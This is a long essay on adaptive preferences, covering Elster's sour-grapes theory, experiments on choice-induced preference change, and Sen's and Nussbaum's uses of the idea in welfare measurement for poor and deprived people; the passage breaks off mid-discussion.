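Holton's preface puts the argument against want-satisfaction in an extreme form. If people's preferences were infinitely adaptive, any policy would satisfy them. To take an invented example, suppose the landowner can keep the gate locked, open it on Sundays, or leave it open. Each row of the table gives the preferences the labourer would have after living under one policy for long enough, and the numbers show how well each policy would satisfy those preferences, from 0 to 10.

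| Preferences formed under | Locked | Open on Sundays | Always open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Open on Sundays | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Always open | 1 | 5 | 10 |

A planner who wants to know how satisfied the labourer would be under each policy has to use the preferences he would have under that policy. The resulting satisfaction scores are on the diagonal, and they are all 10. Let u_p(q) be the satisfaction that policy q gives to someone whose preferences formed under policy p. Complete adaptation means that u_p(p) = 10 for every p, so u_p(p) − u_q(q) = 0 for any two policies p and q. With a thousand such labourers, total satisfaction would be 10,000 under every policy.

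The planner might instead use the labourer's present preferences and read along a single row. But each row has its highest number under the policy that produced those preferences. The labourer prefers the gate locked if it is already locked and open if it is already open, so the planner would always endorse whatever policy was in force.

Adaptation in real life is rarely complete, but incomplete adaptation does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the labourer's want-satisfaction is 9 behind a locked gate and 8 with an open one, because a man who can go anywhere sometimes wonders what he is missing. By that measure the locked gate is better, because the labourer is better at resigning himself to having no choice than at living with choices. A utilitarian who cares only about how people feel may accept that conclusion, but most people would find it odd to lock up a man who, once free,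 would rate being locked up at 1.

### How to recognize an autonomous want

To avoid such verdicts, Elster needs a way to tell which wants adaptation has produced, and he starts from a debate about freedom. Isaiah Berlin had argued that being free cannot just mean being able to do what one wants, because then a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to want less. Berlin preferred to count the options open to a person, including those she doesn't want. In the Sen and Williams collection, Elster takes the intermediate view that a free man is free to do all the things he autonomously wants to do. On this view, a tyrant does not free his subjects by conditioning them, though a person may free himself by deliberately reshaping his own desires.

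Elster proposes that if a person wants to do something and knows he is free to do it or not, then necessity cannot be the source of the want. A labourer who stays on the estate while the gate stands open meets this condition. A person's other wants can also provide indirect evidence. A prisoner who wants many things he cannot have evidently does not adapt much, so if he also says he likes reading in his cell, we have some reason to believe him.

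For welfare, Elster draws two signs from these ideas. Adaptation is less likely to have shaped someone's wants if her feasible set is large or if her wants go well beyond it. We should be more suspicious when her favourite available option is also her favourite of all the options she can think of. But such a match does not prove adaptation, since she may be lucky or may have planned her character.

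Elster therefore adds a formal condition, which he describes as quite tentative. Let S₁ and S₂ be two feasible sets. Write x P₁ y if the person strictly prefers x to y when S₁ is feasible, and x P₂ y if she strictly prefers x to y when S₂ is. For autonomous preferences, there should be no options x and y, feasible or not, such that

x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

The condition allows strict preferences to fade into indifference. Someone who can no longer afford any house may stop caring whether she would like a cottage or a villa. It also allows indifference to turn into strict preference, as when she starts to notice differences among the flats she can afford. It excludes only complete reversals. When the fox turns away from the grapes, it should not also reverse its preference for raspberries over strawberries. A character planner may raise the berries to the level of the grapes, but Elster thinks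 raising them above the grapes would go beyond what the situation calls for.

His most striking example is a man who, while free, would rather be a free civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once he is in the camp and can no longer be free, he prefers being a guard to being a free civilian, and ranks being a prisoner last. Both before and after his arrest, he can have his favourite option, so the reversals in his ranking reveal what has happened to him, while comparing his wants with his means would not. He used to prefer being a prisoner to being a guard, and losing his freedom gives him no reason to change his mind about that. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still preferred both to being a guard, Elster would have seen evidence of a truly Stoic mastery of self.

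### The Industrial Revolution

Elster applies the theory mainly to the question of whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing. Historians who disagree about this look at wages, health and employment between 1750 and 1850. Elster thinks anyone interested in welfare must also ask what happened to people's aspirations, because their wants may have grown faster than their ability to satisfy them.

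Let x be the old society, y the industrial society that replaced it, and z a possible society that shares the benefits of industry more widely. Elster's essay contains no figures, so the ones below are illustrations that fit his assumptions. They give average satisfaction in a population of constant size.

| | x (old) | y (industrial) | z (fairer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the old preferences | 5 | 3 | 4 |
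| By the new preferences | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Before industrialization, people lived in x and preferred it to both y and z. Afterwards they live in y and would hate to return to x, but they have begun to want z. Their actual satisfaction has fallen from 5 to 4. Elster imagines them saying that they were happier before they got these fancy things but would be miserable without them now.

A utilitarian who knows only how people rank the options can't say whether the change was good. The old preferences put x above y, the new ones reverse this, and there is no third ranking to settle the matter. A utilitarian who can measure and add up satisfaction would conclude that industrialization was a mistake, since 5 is more than 4. Elster rejects this conclusion. He thinks that people who have started to want more than their surroundings offer have become more autonomous, and that the smallest loss of welfare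 cannot always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy. He cites Friedrich Engels, who believed that pre-industrial life had been cosy and romantic but unworthy of human beings. Elster suspects that Engels exaggerated the cosiness but sees some truth in the remark. We do not want to solve social problems with huge doses of tranquillizers, and in his view people who adapt are tranquillizing themselves.

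Elster does not mean that people should always want more. He thinks the pursuit of material goods becomes something like an addiction beyond some point, but he denies that early industrialization had reached it.

Elster does not discuss one possible reply based on these numbers. If y leads to z, satisfaction will eventually rise to 6, so a patient utilitarian can approve of the whole process. This holds only if people's aspirations stay the same. If living in z makes people want something even better, their satisfaction may fall back to 4 or lower.

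Elster does discuss another reply and admits that he has no complete answer to it. People may have been frustrated in y because they had false hopes, and a utilitarian could refuse to count frustration that rests on an irrational belief. Elster knew a similar puzzle from *The American Soldier*, a study of American servicemen that found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton explained this by excessive expectations. Elster suggests instead that frequent promotions release soldiers from adaptive preferences, so they begin to want what they had earlier written off. The utilitarian's reply applies only to frustration caused by false hopes. Suppose these account for 1.5 points of the frustration in y. Without them satisfaction would have been 5.5, industrialization would have been an improvement by utilitarian standards,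 and the example would no longer be an objection.

Elster responds that even a realistic hope of getting ahead can make people acutely dissatisfied, and that whether to accept utilitarianism should hardly depend on such empirical details. He says he is not fully confident in either response. I put more weight on the second, if only because the utilitarian principle is supposed to be right for possible cases as well as actual ones.

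### Mongin's objections

Mongin complains that Elster confuses two things preferences might depend on, a person's situation and the set of options open to her. The fox's preference depends on its feasible set, because it cannot reach the grapes. The person who wants to be in London when he is in Paris can take the train whenever he likes, so his feasible set is the same in both cities and only his situation changes. Mongin thinks the proverb that the grass is greener on the other side of the fence is a better opposite to the fable, because the fence keeps the grass out of reach.

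Elster anticipates something like this and says that the distinction is only conceptual. A farm worker can choose among many kinds of farming and a city worker among many kinds of city life, so a change of place is also a change of options. But the distinction has practical consequences. Two labourers might live all their lives on neighbouring estates, one behind a locked gate and the other behind an open one. If they are equally attached to home, familiarity is enough to explain the attachment, and there is no reason to attribute it to the lock. To support his theory, Elster needs cases in which the lock makes a difference.

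Mongin also doubts that people can rank societies they can barely imagine. Consumers can compare baskets of goods they cannot afford, but Elster's villagers have to compare their own way of life with factory towns that do not exist yet, and with a fairer version of those towns. Mongin calls this a premonition of the society to come. He observes that ordinary utilitarians need much less information, since they compare only how satisfied the villagers were in x with how satisfied the workers are in y.

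This objection does not affect the core of the example. The fall from 5 to 4 involves only people's satisfaction with the lives they actually lead. The claim that nobody would go back requires the workers to rate x at 2, and the first generation of workers could remember x. The puzzle does not depend on the villagers' opinions of y and z, which are the doubtful figures.

The remaining objection is that Elster's tests conflict in his own main example. The workers want z and cannot have it, which is a sign that their preferences are autonomous. But people preferred x to y before industrialization, by 5 to 3, and y to x afterwards, by 4 to 2, and the formal condition for autonomy forbids such a strict reversal.

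Leaving the villagers' opinions blank would also remove this conflict, since a person who never ranked x against y cannot have reversed her ranking. But the condition would then not apply to the large social changes that interest Elster most. We can find a better diagnosis in the fable. Suppose someone lowers the vine, and the fox, which had come to prefer going without grapes, wants them again. Its preference has reversed, but only because the earlier adaptation has worn off. A reversal can show that something is wrong with one of two preferences without showing which one. If the villagers' preference for x was the adapted one, as Elster believes, we should expect a reversal once the adaptation wears off.

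Learning causes a similar difficulty. Someone who moves to a city and learns that she was wrong about it may reverse several strict preferences for good reasons. The condition is therefore useful only as a warning sign, and only when the person has learned nothing relevant in the meantime.

### How much of the argument stands

If people come to want whatever they get, and want it equally, then satisfying their wants cannot be a reason for giving them one thing rather than another. This argument from complete adaptation does not depend on the formal condition, a definition of autonomy or anybody's opinion of imaginary societies. How often people come close to adapting completely is an empirical question. A utilitarian like Ng, who values happiness for its own sake, can accept the conclusion and say that the choice between policies would not matter in such a case. To disagree with him, one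 has to share Holton's judgment that the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

Elster's claim that the origin of a preference can discredit it needs to be weaker than it first appears. He accepts that a belief produced by wishful thinking may be true, and that the person may even have good evidence for it, though that evidence is not why she believes it. The same should hold for preferences. The labourer may have come to love the estate because he could not leave, and the estate may still offer him friends and work worth staying for. Knowing how his preference arose gives us a reason to look for other grounds for it, but does not show that there are none, or what he would have wanted if he had been free to leave.

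The weight Elster gives to autonomy is a moral judgment, which he supports mainly by appealing to intuitions about tranquillizers and industrial workers. He had hoped to judge desires without a full theory of the right and the good, and Mongin ends his assessment by asking whether Elster's broad theory is one after all. The suspicion seems fair for the verdict on the Industrial Revolution, which requires someone to decide how much satisfaction a gain in autonomy is worth. It seems less fair for the more modest claim that policymakers should ask how people came to want what they want. Schliesser, reassessing the book thirty-five years after it appeared, credits its focus on adaptive preferences with opening important questions for political theory and policy science.

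The landowner can partly answer the question in the labourer's case by unlocking the gate, making sure the labourer knows it, and giving him time to find out what lies beyond. Elster's test of being free to do otherwise does not work on the first morning, because a preference formed behind a locked gate may persist for months or years after the gate is unlocked. If the labourer has seen the town and still prefers the estate, the lock is a much less likely explanation of his preference, and the landowner has lost only the power to keep him there.

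## Experiments on whether people stop wanting what they cannot have

To test whether restricting people's options changes what they want, an experimenter needs two groups who differ only in what they can have. No one has randomly assigned labourers to locked and unlocked estates, but psychologists have tried milder versions since the 1950s. They have let people choose between two household goods, changed voters' expectations about who would win an election, and told students that they had done badly on a test. Most of the experiments involve choices. Someone who takes one of two goods can no longer have the other, so she is roughly in the position of the fox who could not reach the grapes, except that she chose to give up the other good.

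### A toaster or a radio

Brehm described the first of these experiments in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* in 1956. He asked 225 women students at the University of Minnesota to rate eight articles, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. Most of them could then choose between two of the articles as payment. Brehm put the chosen one back in its box, tied it with string and placed it with the woman's belongings so that she would believe it was hers. Later, with the goods out of sight, she rated all eight again.

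Brehm was testing Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when what they know conflicts with what they have done, and try to reduce the discomfort. A woman who takes the radio still knows what was good about the toaster. She can feel better by thinking more highly of the radio or less highly of the toaster, and she should need to do this more if she had liked them almost equally. After choosing, some of the women also read a report on the strengths and weaknesses of both products, which Brehm thought would help them change their minds.

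The table gives the average changes in rating, after Brehm's correction for the tendency of high and low ratings to drift towards the middle.

| Situation | Read about the goods | Chosen or given good | Rejected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close choice | No | +0.26 | −0.66 |
| Close choice | Yes | +0.38 | −0.41 |
| Easy choice | No | +0.38 | −0.24 |
| Easy choice | Yes | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Gift, no choice | Yes | 0.00 | – |

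After a close choice, the ratings of the two goods moved apart by 0.92 points, or by 0.79 among the women who had read about them. Most of this change was a fall in the rating of the rejected good, which resembles the fox's response to the grapes. Ownership alone doesn't explain the rise in the rating of the chosen good, because women who received an article as a gift did not come to like it more. At the end Brehm explained the experiment, and only two or three women resented not getting their article. A third rating at that point, when the women knew they wouldn't get the article, would have come closer to the fox's situation than either of the earlier two.

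Brehm left out 48 women who had chosen the item they rated lower. He thought this was harmless because their ratings had also moved, if anything, towards what they chose.

### How ratings can spread while preferences stay the same

More than fifty years later, Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that experiments of this type would find such a spread even if nobody's preferences changed. A rating measures a preference imperfectly, and a choice gives further information about the same preference. When experimenters sort goods into "chosen" and "rejected", they therefore partly separate the goods that the person first underrated from those she overrated.

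Suppose a woman's liking for a radio is 6 and her liking for a toaster is 5, and that neither ever changes. Each time she rates a good, she is equally likely to rate it one point too low, exactly right or one point too high. To make the choice close, the experimenter offers her two goods only if she has rated them equally. Either she underrates the radio and both get 5, or she overrates the toaster and both get 6. These cases are equally likely, so each good's first rating averages 5.5. She then chooses the radio because she likes it more. When she rates the goods again, with fresh errors, the radio averages 6 and the toaster 5. On average, the chosen good's rating has risen by half a point and the rejected good's has fallen by half a point, a total spread of 1.

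She need not choose perfectly for this to happen. If she takes the radio three times out of four, the average spread is

¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.5.

It disappears only if she chooses at random, because then her choice says nothing about which good she prefers.

Brehm's exclusions add to the problem. A woman who rates the toaster above the radio and then takes the radio probably overrated the toaster. Brehm dropped such women from the choice groups, but he couldn't drop them from the gift group because he never asked that group to choose. The groups therefore differed in their preferences before anyone had made a choice. His remark about the 48 women doesn't answer this objection, because the artefact would also move their later ratings towards what they chose.

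Chen and Risen found the same mistake in an experiment on four-year-olds. Each child rated three stickers equally, then chose one of them, A, over another, B. When the children were offered B or the third sticker, C, they picked B only 37 per cent of the time. The experimenters had expected 50 per cent, so they concluded that rejecting B had made it less attractive. But a child who prefers A to B must rank the three as ABC, ACB or CAB, and C comes before B in two of these orders. If the orders are equally common, about 33 per cent of children would pick B without any change in their preferences.

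Chen and Risen also offered a general proof. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* argues that their theorem is wrong as stated but can be recovered in a particular case. One doubtful step in the proof assumes that a gap between two first ratings will persist on average, but gaps that are partly due to error tend to shrink. The radio and toaster example avoids this problem because its first ratings are equal.

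### Choosing too late or choosing blind

To measure the artefact, Chen and Risen asked eighty people at the University of Chicago to rank fifteen art prints twice. Half of them chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. The other half made the same choice after the second ranking, so it could not have affected how they ranked the prints, but the prints they later chose and rejected still moved apart by 1.75 places. The difference between the groups was not significant. When Chen and Risen analysed the same data in Brehm's way, leaving out people in the first group who chose the ninth-ranked print, they found a "significant" effect of choice.

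In a second experiment, 100 people knew they would receive the print they chose and not the other one. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose early and 0.94 for those who chose late (p = 0.06), so about half of the apparent effect was an artefact. The remaining difference of one place is a little under 0.4 of a standard deviation, a modest effect that may be real.

Another solution is to make sure that the choice reveals nothing about existing preferences. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, had 21 people rate eighty holiday destinations on a six-point scale and then told them that pairs of names would flash on a screen too briefly to see. The screen showed only nonsense characters. The participants pressed a button to "choose", and the computer then displayed two destinations and marked the one on the side they had picked. They later rated the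 marked destinations about a tenth of a point higher than before. Their ratings of the rejected destinations did not change.

In this experiment, people therefore came to like what they thought they had chosen, but they showed no sour grapes. In two further groups, of 19 and 20 people, the computer openly made the selection and neither rating changed. This counts against using these experiments to explain the fox, since the fox didn't choose to leave the grapes. The samples were small, though, and all the choices were hypothetical.

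Johansson (2013) used a different deception, misleading people about which of two faces they had picked as more attractive. These people later more often chose the face they had originally rejected, and rated it higher even when they saw it alone. This is hard to explain by a preference that their first choice revealed, because they had first chosen the other face.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, combined four early experiments that dealt with the artefact and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of conventional studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants. They estimated the effect at 0.40, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and found no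 sign that publication bias explained it. If we read this as a difference between two groups with normally distributed scores, someone who has just chosen will show more spread than someone in the control group about 61 times out of 100, compared with 50 by chance.

I think this establishes that choosing can change people's ratings, but it is less clear that it changes what they will do. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested this with real-money choices. A participant might first choose between a lottery with a 32 per cent chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50, and a second lottery that was plainly better or plainly worse. The experimenters randomly decided which, so they controlled whether she took or rejected the first lottery without deceiving her. Later she chose between that first lottery and a new one with a different balance of risk and reward. Each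 participant went through eight such cases. Among the 586 people in the main analysis, those who had taken the original lotteries later chose them 6.05 times out of eight on average, and those who had rejected them chose them 6.02 times.

This is good evidence that picking something doesn't by itself make people pick it again, at least with gambles. It is weaker evidence against Brehm, as Alós-Ferrer and Granic recognize, because someone who turns down a plainly worse lottery gives up nothing they might regret. People also have little room to change their minds about what a lottery is like, whereas they can always imagine a holiday in Greece differently. But *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports another null result, from an experiment where participants compared the items directly instead of only rating them.

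It is also uncertain how long the changes last. Sharot and colleagues asked people to rate destinations again about three years after choosing, and reported that the effect had endured. To control for the artefact, they had the same people make another set of choices after the last rating. Izuma and Murayama were unconvinced, because these choices came three years after the first set, so the noise in them could have been different, and because Sharot and colleagues did not report a significant difference between the two sets at the later date.

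### When the grapes move out of reach

In a second group of experiments, people make no choice and learn only that something has become more or less likely. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans just before the American presidential election of 2000. They varied how likely George W. Bush or Al Gore seemed to win, and asked how desirable each result would be. Democrats and Republicans liked their own candidate less when he seemed likely to lose, and they liked the opposing candidate more when he seemed likely to win. (The second reaction is the "sweet lemon" of the title.)

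Kay and colleagues found the effect only among people with a personal stake in the outcome. This favours the explanation that they were preparing themselves for a result they could not prevent. A voter might also reasonably take a candidate's popularity as a sign of merits she has missed, but people without a stake could make the same inference. The finding also suggests that people can come to think better of an outcome they did not choose, although ratings had not changed when Sharot's computer did the choosing. Perhaps a hypothetical holiday mattered too little to the participants.

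The effect is far too small to change which candidate people prefer. A Democrat who rates a Gore victory at 8 and a Bush victory at 3 may shift her ratings to 7 and 4 when Bush pulls ahead, but she still prefers Gore.

*Inaugurating Rationalization* reports three field studies, one of them preregistered, of how attitudes shifted when a real change took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably in the days just after it came into force than in the days just before. The same happened with a smoking ban in Ontario and with Donald Trump's presidency. Everyone had known since the election that Trump would take office, so the inauguration gave his opponents little new information. However, the studies could not randomly assign when each change took effect, and news coverage or ceremony may have caused some of the shift.

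Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent imitated the fable most closely, in six experiments on failure with 1,304 participants, which Pedersen (2020) summarizes in *Greener grass or sour grapes?* In five of them, people took a practice trial of a cognitive test and were randomly given good or poor feedback. In the other, the feedback concerned their academic performance. People given poor feedback expected less happiness from a future top score than those given good feedback. When everyone later got a top score on the actual test, the two groups were equally happy, so those given poor feedback had underestimated how good success would feel.

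These students resemble the fox more than Brehm's women do, because they tried to get something and fell short. They also learned, by getting a high score, that their opinion of it had been wrong. The experiments don't show that they stopped wanting a high score, since a person can expect less joy from success and still prefer it to failure. A high score was also still within reach, though poor feedback presumably made it seem harder to get.

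### Wanting the forbidden more

Sjåstad had reason to expect the opposite result. He tells Folkestad in *Why do we give up so easily?* that, in traditional models of scarcity, people value a resource more when it becomes scarce. Psychologists predict a similar response to prohibitions, called reactance, in which people resist a restriction on their freedom and value the lost freedom more. If an employer bans personal calls at work, for example, his staff may want to call home more than they did before. Elster would call such a preference counteradaptive.

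A theory that lets people value a lost option either less or more must predict when each will happen. One proposal is that it depends on whether the restriction is absolute, because resistance has some point while the decision is open but only prolongs the frustration afterwards. In experiments on restrictive policies, people who believed that a restriction was certain to take effect viewed it more favourably than a control group did, and cared less about the freedom they would lose. People who believed it might still fall through viewed it less favourably than the control group, and cared more about the freedom.

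The field studies fit this account, since people's opinions of the bans improved once the bans were in force. Elster's suggestion about the American servicemen, who were more frustrated about promotion in the services where promotion was common, also fits. If the landowner locks the gate but tells the labourer he might change his mind, the labourer may want to leave more than he did when the gate was open. The lock would cause both his contentment when it is permanent and his anger when it might be removed, so a planner who measured his wants under only one of these policies could overestimate or underestimate his desire to leave.

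### Whether dissonance explains the change

Most of these researchers thought dissonance was at least part of the explanation, but recent work has made this less certain. In another classic experiment on dissonance, people write an essay against their own opinion. For example, a student who opposes higher fees writes in favour of them. If she believes she was free to refuse, she can't excuse the essay by saying she had to write it, so the theory predicts that her opinion will move further towards what she wrote than if she believed she had no choice.

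*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024) reports an attempt by many laboratories to repeat this result, based on an earlier experiment by Croyle and Cooper. Among people asked to argue against their own view, those who felt free to refuse changed their opinions no more than those who felt they had little choice. This result and its size hardly depended on which participants the researchers excluded or how they measured attitudes. But people who argued against their own view changed their opinions more than people who wrote on a neutral subject. A planned reanalysis of the data by culture covers 3,822 participants in 18 countries.

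The second finding is compatible with dissonance, since writing against one's convictions may be uncomfortable even under orders. A simpler explanation is that people who spend time thinking of arguments for a view sometimes find them persuasive. The missing effect of choice is more damaging to dissonance theory, because freedom to refuse was supposed to produce the discomfort. Replying to commentators in *When replication fails*, Sleegers (2024) adds that research on dissonance has suffered from small samples and a lack of open data and methods. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a later commentary, looks for better evidence outside the laboratory, in studies of military conscription, fraternity hazing and failed prophecies.

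The replication doesn't cast the same doubt on the 43 studies of choosing between goods, which used a different procedure and controlled for its known fault. But it does make other explanations of their results more attractive. Sharot and colleagues mention self-perception, the theory that people infer what they like from watching what they do, so that someone who believes she picked Greece concludes that she must like it. Lee and Holyoak (2023) propose that ratings change because a hard choice makes people think and refine their estimates of the options. The usual control group does not rule this out, because its members choose only after the second rating and so haven't had to think about the choice before then. Blind choices rule it out, but they produced only a small rise in the ratings of chosen destinations and no fall in those of rejected ones.

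### From a change in ratings to a fault

The difference between these explanations matters more to Elster than the size of the effect. A woman who lowers her rating of the toaster because she has thought harder about how often she eats toast has learned something, but if she lowers it to avoid regretting that she didn't get the toaster, a drive has changed her preference without her awareness. Either process could lower her rating from 5.23 to 4.57, the average fall after a close choice in Brehm's experiment, and nobody knows which figure was closer to what a toaster was worth to her.

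The students who failed their practice test are easier to judge, because the experimenters then gave them success and asked how it felt. By Hume's standard, their lowered expectations rested on a false supposition. But their mistake was in predicting how happy success would make them. A student who correctly predicted that she would enjoy success less after giving up on it would not have made that mistake.

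The small effects are also weak evidence about a labourer who has lived behind a locked gate for forty years, because an hour-long experiment can't show how far his preferences would move. They would have to move a long way to reach the complete adaptation that makes want-satisfaction useless as a guide. Most of the movement in Brehm's data would not violate Elster's formal condition, which forbids only reversals. Brehm kept in his analysis the women who chose the good they had already rated higher, and on average they ended up preferring it by a wider margin.

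## Poverty, disability and the defence of adapted preferences

The economist Amartya Sen took up adaptation in the 1980s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum followed him, because both were concerned with people like the labourer. They used surveys and interviews with people who had been poor all their lives, rather than experiments. Elster had asked whether the labourer's wants were his own, whereas Sen asked whether a government could judge how well the labourer was living by how content he was.

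### Contentment and deprivation

Sen objected to measuring well-being by happiness or satisfied desires. Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes his 1985 remark that a hungry, homeless and sick person can score high on either scale if he has "learned to have 'realistic' desires and to take pleasure in small mercies". Sen proposed that governments look instead at people's capabilities, what they are able to do and be, such as eating enough or learning to read.

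Suppose a health ministry can build one clinic and asks the residents of two towns to rate their satisfaction with their health from 0 to 10. The rich town averages 6, because people there dislike waiting for appointments. The poor town averages 7, although infants there die at three times the rate. If the ministry builds where satisfaction is lower, it will choose the rich town. People in the poor town may be sensible to stay cheerful, since complaining would not get them a doctor, but the ministry would be wrong to treat their cheerfulness as a measure of what they need.

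Sen therefore has less to prove than Elster. He has to show that people can be content while deprived, but not that their contentment is irrational or isn't their own. Nussbaum goes further. She considers a preference deformed if injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit leads someone not to want an item on her list of central capabilities. She doesn't object to adaptation as such. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that she thinks people are better off for giving up a childhood wish to fly.

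Robeyns points out that adaptation is a problem for Sen's approach too. If a community decides by discussion which capabilities matter, people brought up with low aspirations may leave some off the list. Someone may also have a capability but not use it because she thinks it is not for people like her, and an observer who respects her choice will see nothing wrong. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which found that among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who did. But some of those who left may have done so because they needed the wages, not because their preferences had adapted. Robeyns also reports David Clark's conclusion, from research on developing countries, that the evidence for adaptation is limited and hard to interpret.

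### The widows of Singur

Sen's most striking example comes from a health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) calls it India's first public health survey and credits it to B. D. Lal and S. C. Seal. Sen reported that 48.5 per cent of the widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. No widow called her health indifferent. Sen did not believe the widows were healthier, because he had other evidence that Indian women got less food and medical care than men.

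A planner who went by these answers would have sent nearly all the medical help to the widowers. If the widows really were in poor health, that is enough to support Sen's point about measurement. But we can't tell from the figures why the widows answered as they did. Some may have thought that aches and tiredness were normal, which is a false belief about health rather than a change in what they wanted. Others may have felt that a widow ought not to complain to a stranger. The two groups' health may also have differed, because widowers could remarry much more easily than widows, so the men who remained widowers may have been older or sicker than average. The answers would reveal an adapted preference only if the widows had stopped minding bad health, and nobody asked them whether they had.

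Later evidence from India is mixed. People in Kerala, where schools and health services are good, report far more illness than the national average, and people in Bihar, one of the poorest states, report far less. Sen took such patterns as a sign that education and contact with doctors help people to recognize illness, although some of the extra illness in Kerala may be real because its population is older. Sen's explanation is a good reason to distrust self-reports, but it again concerns people's beliefs about their health rather than their preferences. In a national survey of 2004, older widows reported 13 per cent more illness than older widowers, so they evidently knew that they were ill, but they were much less likely to seek treatment.

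*Morbidity in India since 1944* found only one published article that had tested Sen's view on Indian household data, a 2009 paper by S. V. Subramanian and colleagues. They found that people with less education generally reported worse health, as one would expect if self-reports were roughly accurate. The Singur survey may therefore be an extreme case, and it would be risky to assume that poor people usually understate their problems.

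### Jayamma at the brick kiln

Nussbaum's main example is Jayamma, whom she met in Trivandrum, in Kerala. Jayamma had carried bricks on her head at a kiln for about forty-five years. Men at the kiln started with the same work but could move on to lighter, better-paid jobs such as moulding the bricks, while women could not, however long they stayed. According to Nussbaum, Jayamma neither protested nor thought she was being wronged. She accepted this as how things were and saw no point in getting upset about it.

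Jayamma's case shows that people can put up with an injustice without complaint, so an employer can't cite their silence as evidence that they consent. It doesn't show that she preferred carrying bricks to moulding them. The philosopher Harriet Baber objects that Jayamma would presumably have taken the better job if anyone had offered it. If so, she had the same preference as the men but fewer options.

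Breakey distinguishes several processes that people tend to lump together as adaptation. One of them, resignation, seems to fit Jayamma better. A resigned person still has the desire but no longer acts on it, because she has learned that nothing she does will help. In what Breakey calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, she loses the desire because it was making her unhappy. The kiln owner could test which had happened by offering Jayamma a moulding job. If she accepts, he only needs to change the rule. If she refuses, her preference may have adapted, or she may just not want to learn a new trade after forty-five years.

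Nussbaum can reply that Jayamma's lack of indignation matters even if she would take the job, because women who don't think they have a claim to promotion are unlikely to demand it. That is plausible and a good reason to tell women about their rights. But telling them would correct a belief about justice, and could leave Jayamma's preference for better pay unchanged.

Breakey adds that resignation may help identify what people need. If people can adapt to living without luxuries but can only resign themselves to having no control over their lives, then perhaps control is a need that adaptation cannot remove. This would give Nussbaum's list some independent support. But resignation and adaptation are hard to tell apart in practice, because neither the resigned person nor the adapted one complains.

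### Four tests for an abandoned career

Most people have given up some ambition they could not achieve, and few seem irrational for it. Philosophers who want to criticize the fox without criticizing these people need a test that separates the cases. Suppose Rosa wanted from childhood to be an airline pilot. She fails the eyesight test and trains as an aircraft mechanic. Ten years later she says she would not want to be a pilot even if the airline changed its rules.

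Elster would ask whether Rosa changed her desires deliberately. Breakey thinks this question is too crude, because most people fall somewhere between training their desires, as a Stoic does, and changing them without noticing, like the fox with the sour grapes. Someone who burns an old lover's photographs or tells herself to grow up is shaping her own desires, though not very methodically. The four tests below are meant to improve on Elster's question.

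Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that character planning leaves a person with a coherent preference structure and that sour grapes does not. People usually have reasons for their preferences, and in sour grapes the preference changes while the reasons stay the same.

Suppose Rosa scores every job out of ten for travel and for evenings at home. At first, travel counts for 70 per cent and evenings for 30 per cent, so a pilot's job, which scores 9 for travel and 1 for evenings, gets 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6. Later the two weights swap.

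| Job | Travel | Evenings at home | Total by her old reasons | Total by her new reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Ship's officer | 8 | 1 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Mechanic | 2 | 8 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

If Rosa has come to care more about her evenings, she now has good reason to prefer being a mechanic to a pilot. She should also have lost interest in being a ship's officer, and if she has, her new preference passes Bovens's test. But if she says that she would hate to be a pilot and would still love to be a ship's officer, her reasons haven't changed and don't support what she says about flying.

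Unfortunately, Rosa can also pass the test by rejecting more jobs. Suppose the thought of flying is so painful that she comes to despise every job that involves travel, including work on ships. Her preferences and her reasons now agree, but only because she has extended her sour grapes from flying to all travel.

In 2009 Donald Bruckner argued that many of the preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational. He counts an adaptive preference as rational if the person would endorse it upon examining it. Even if she did not acquire the preference autonomously, it is enough that she could have "autonomously retained" it, in a phrase Breakey quotes. Rosa's preference is therefore rational if she would be happy with her change of mind once she noticed it. The fox's preference in the fable is harder to defend as rational because its belief about the grapes is unfounded.

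Breakey supports this approach with the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult she is free of them and loves the game. Stopping her from playing would harm her, just as it would harm Regan's artist to frustrate her ambition.

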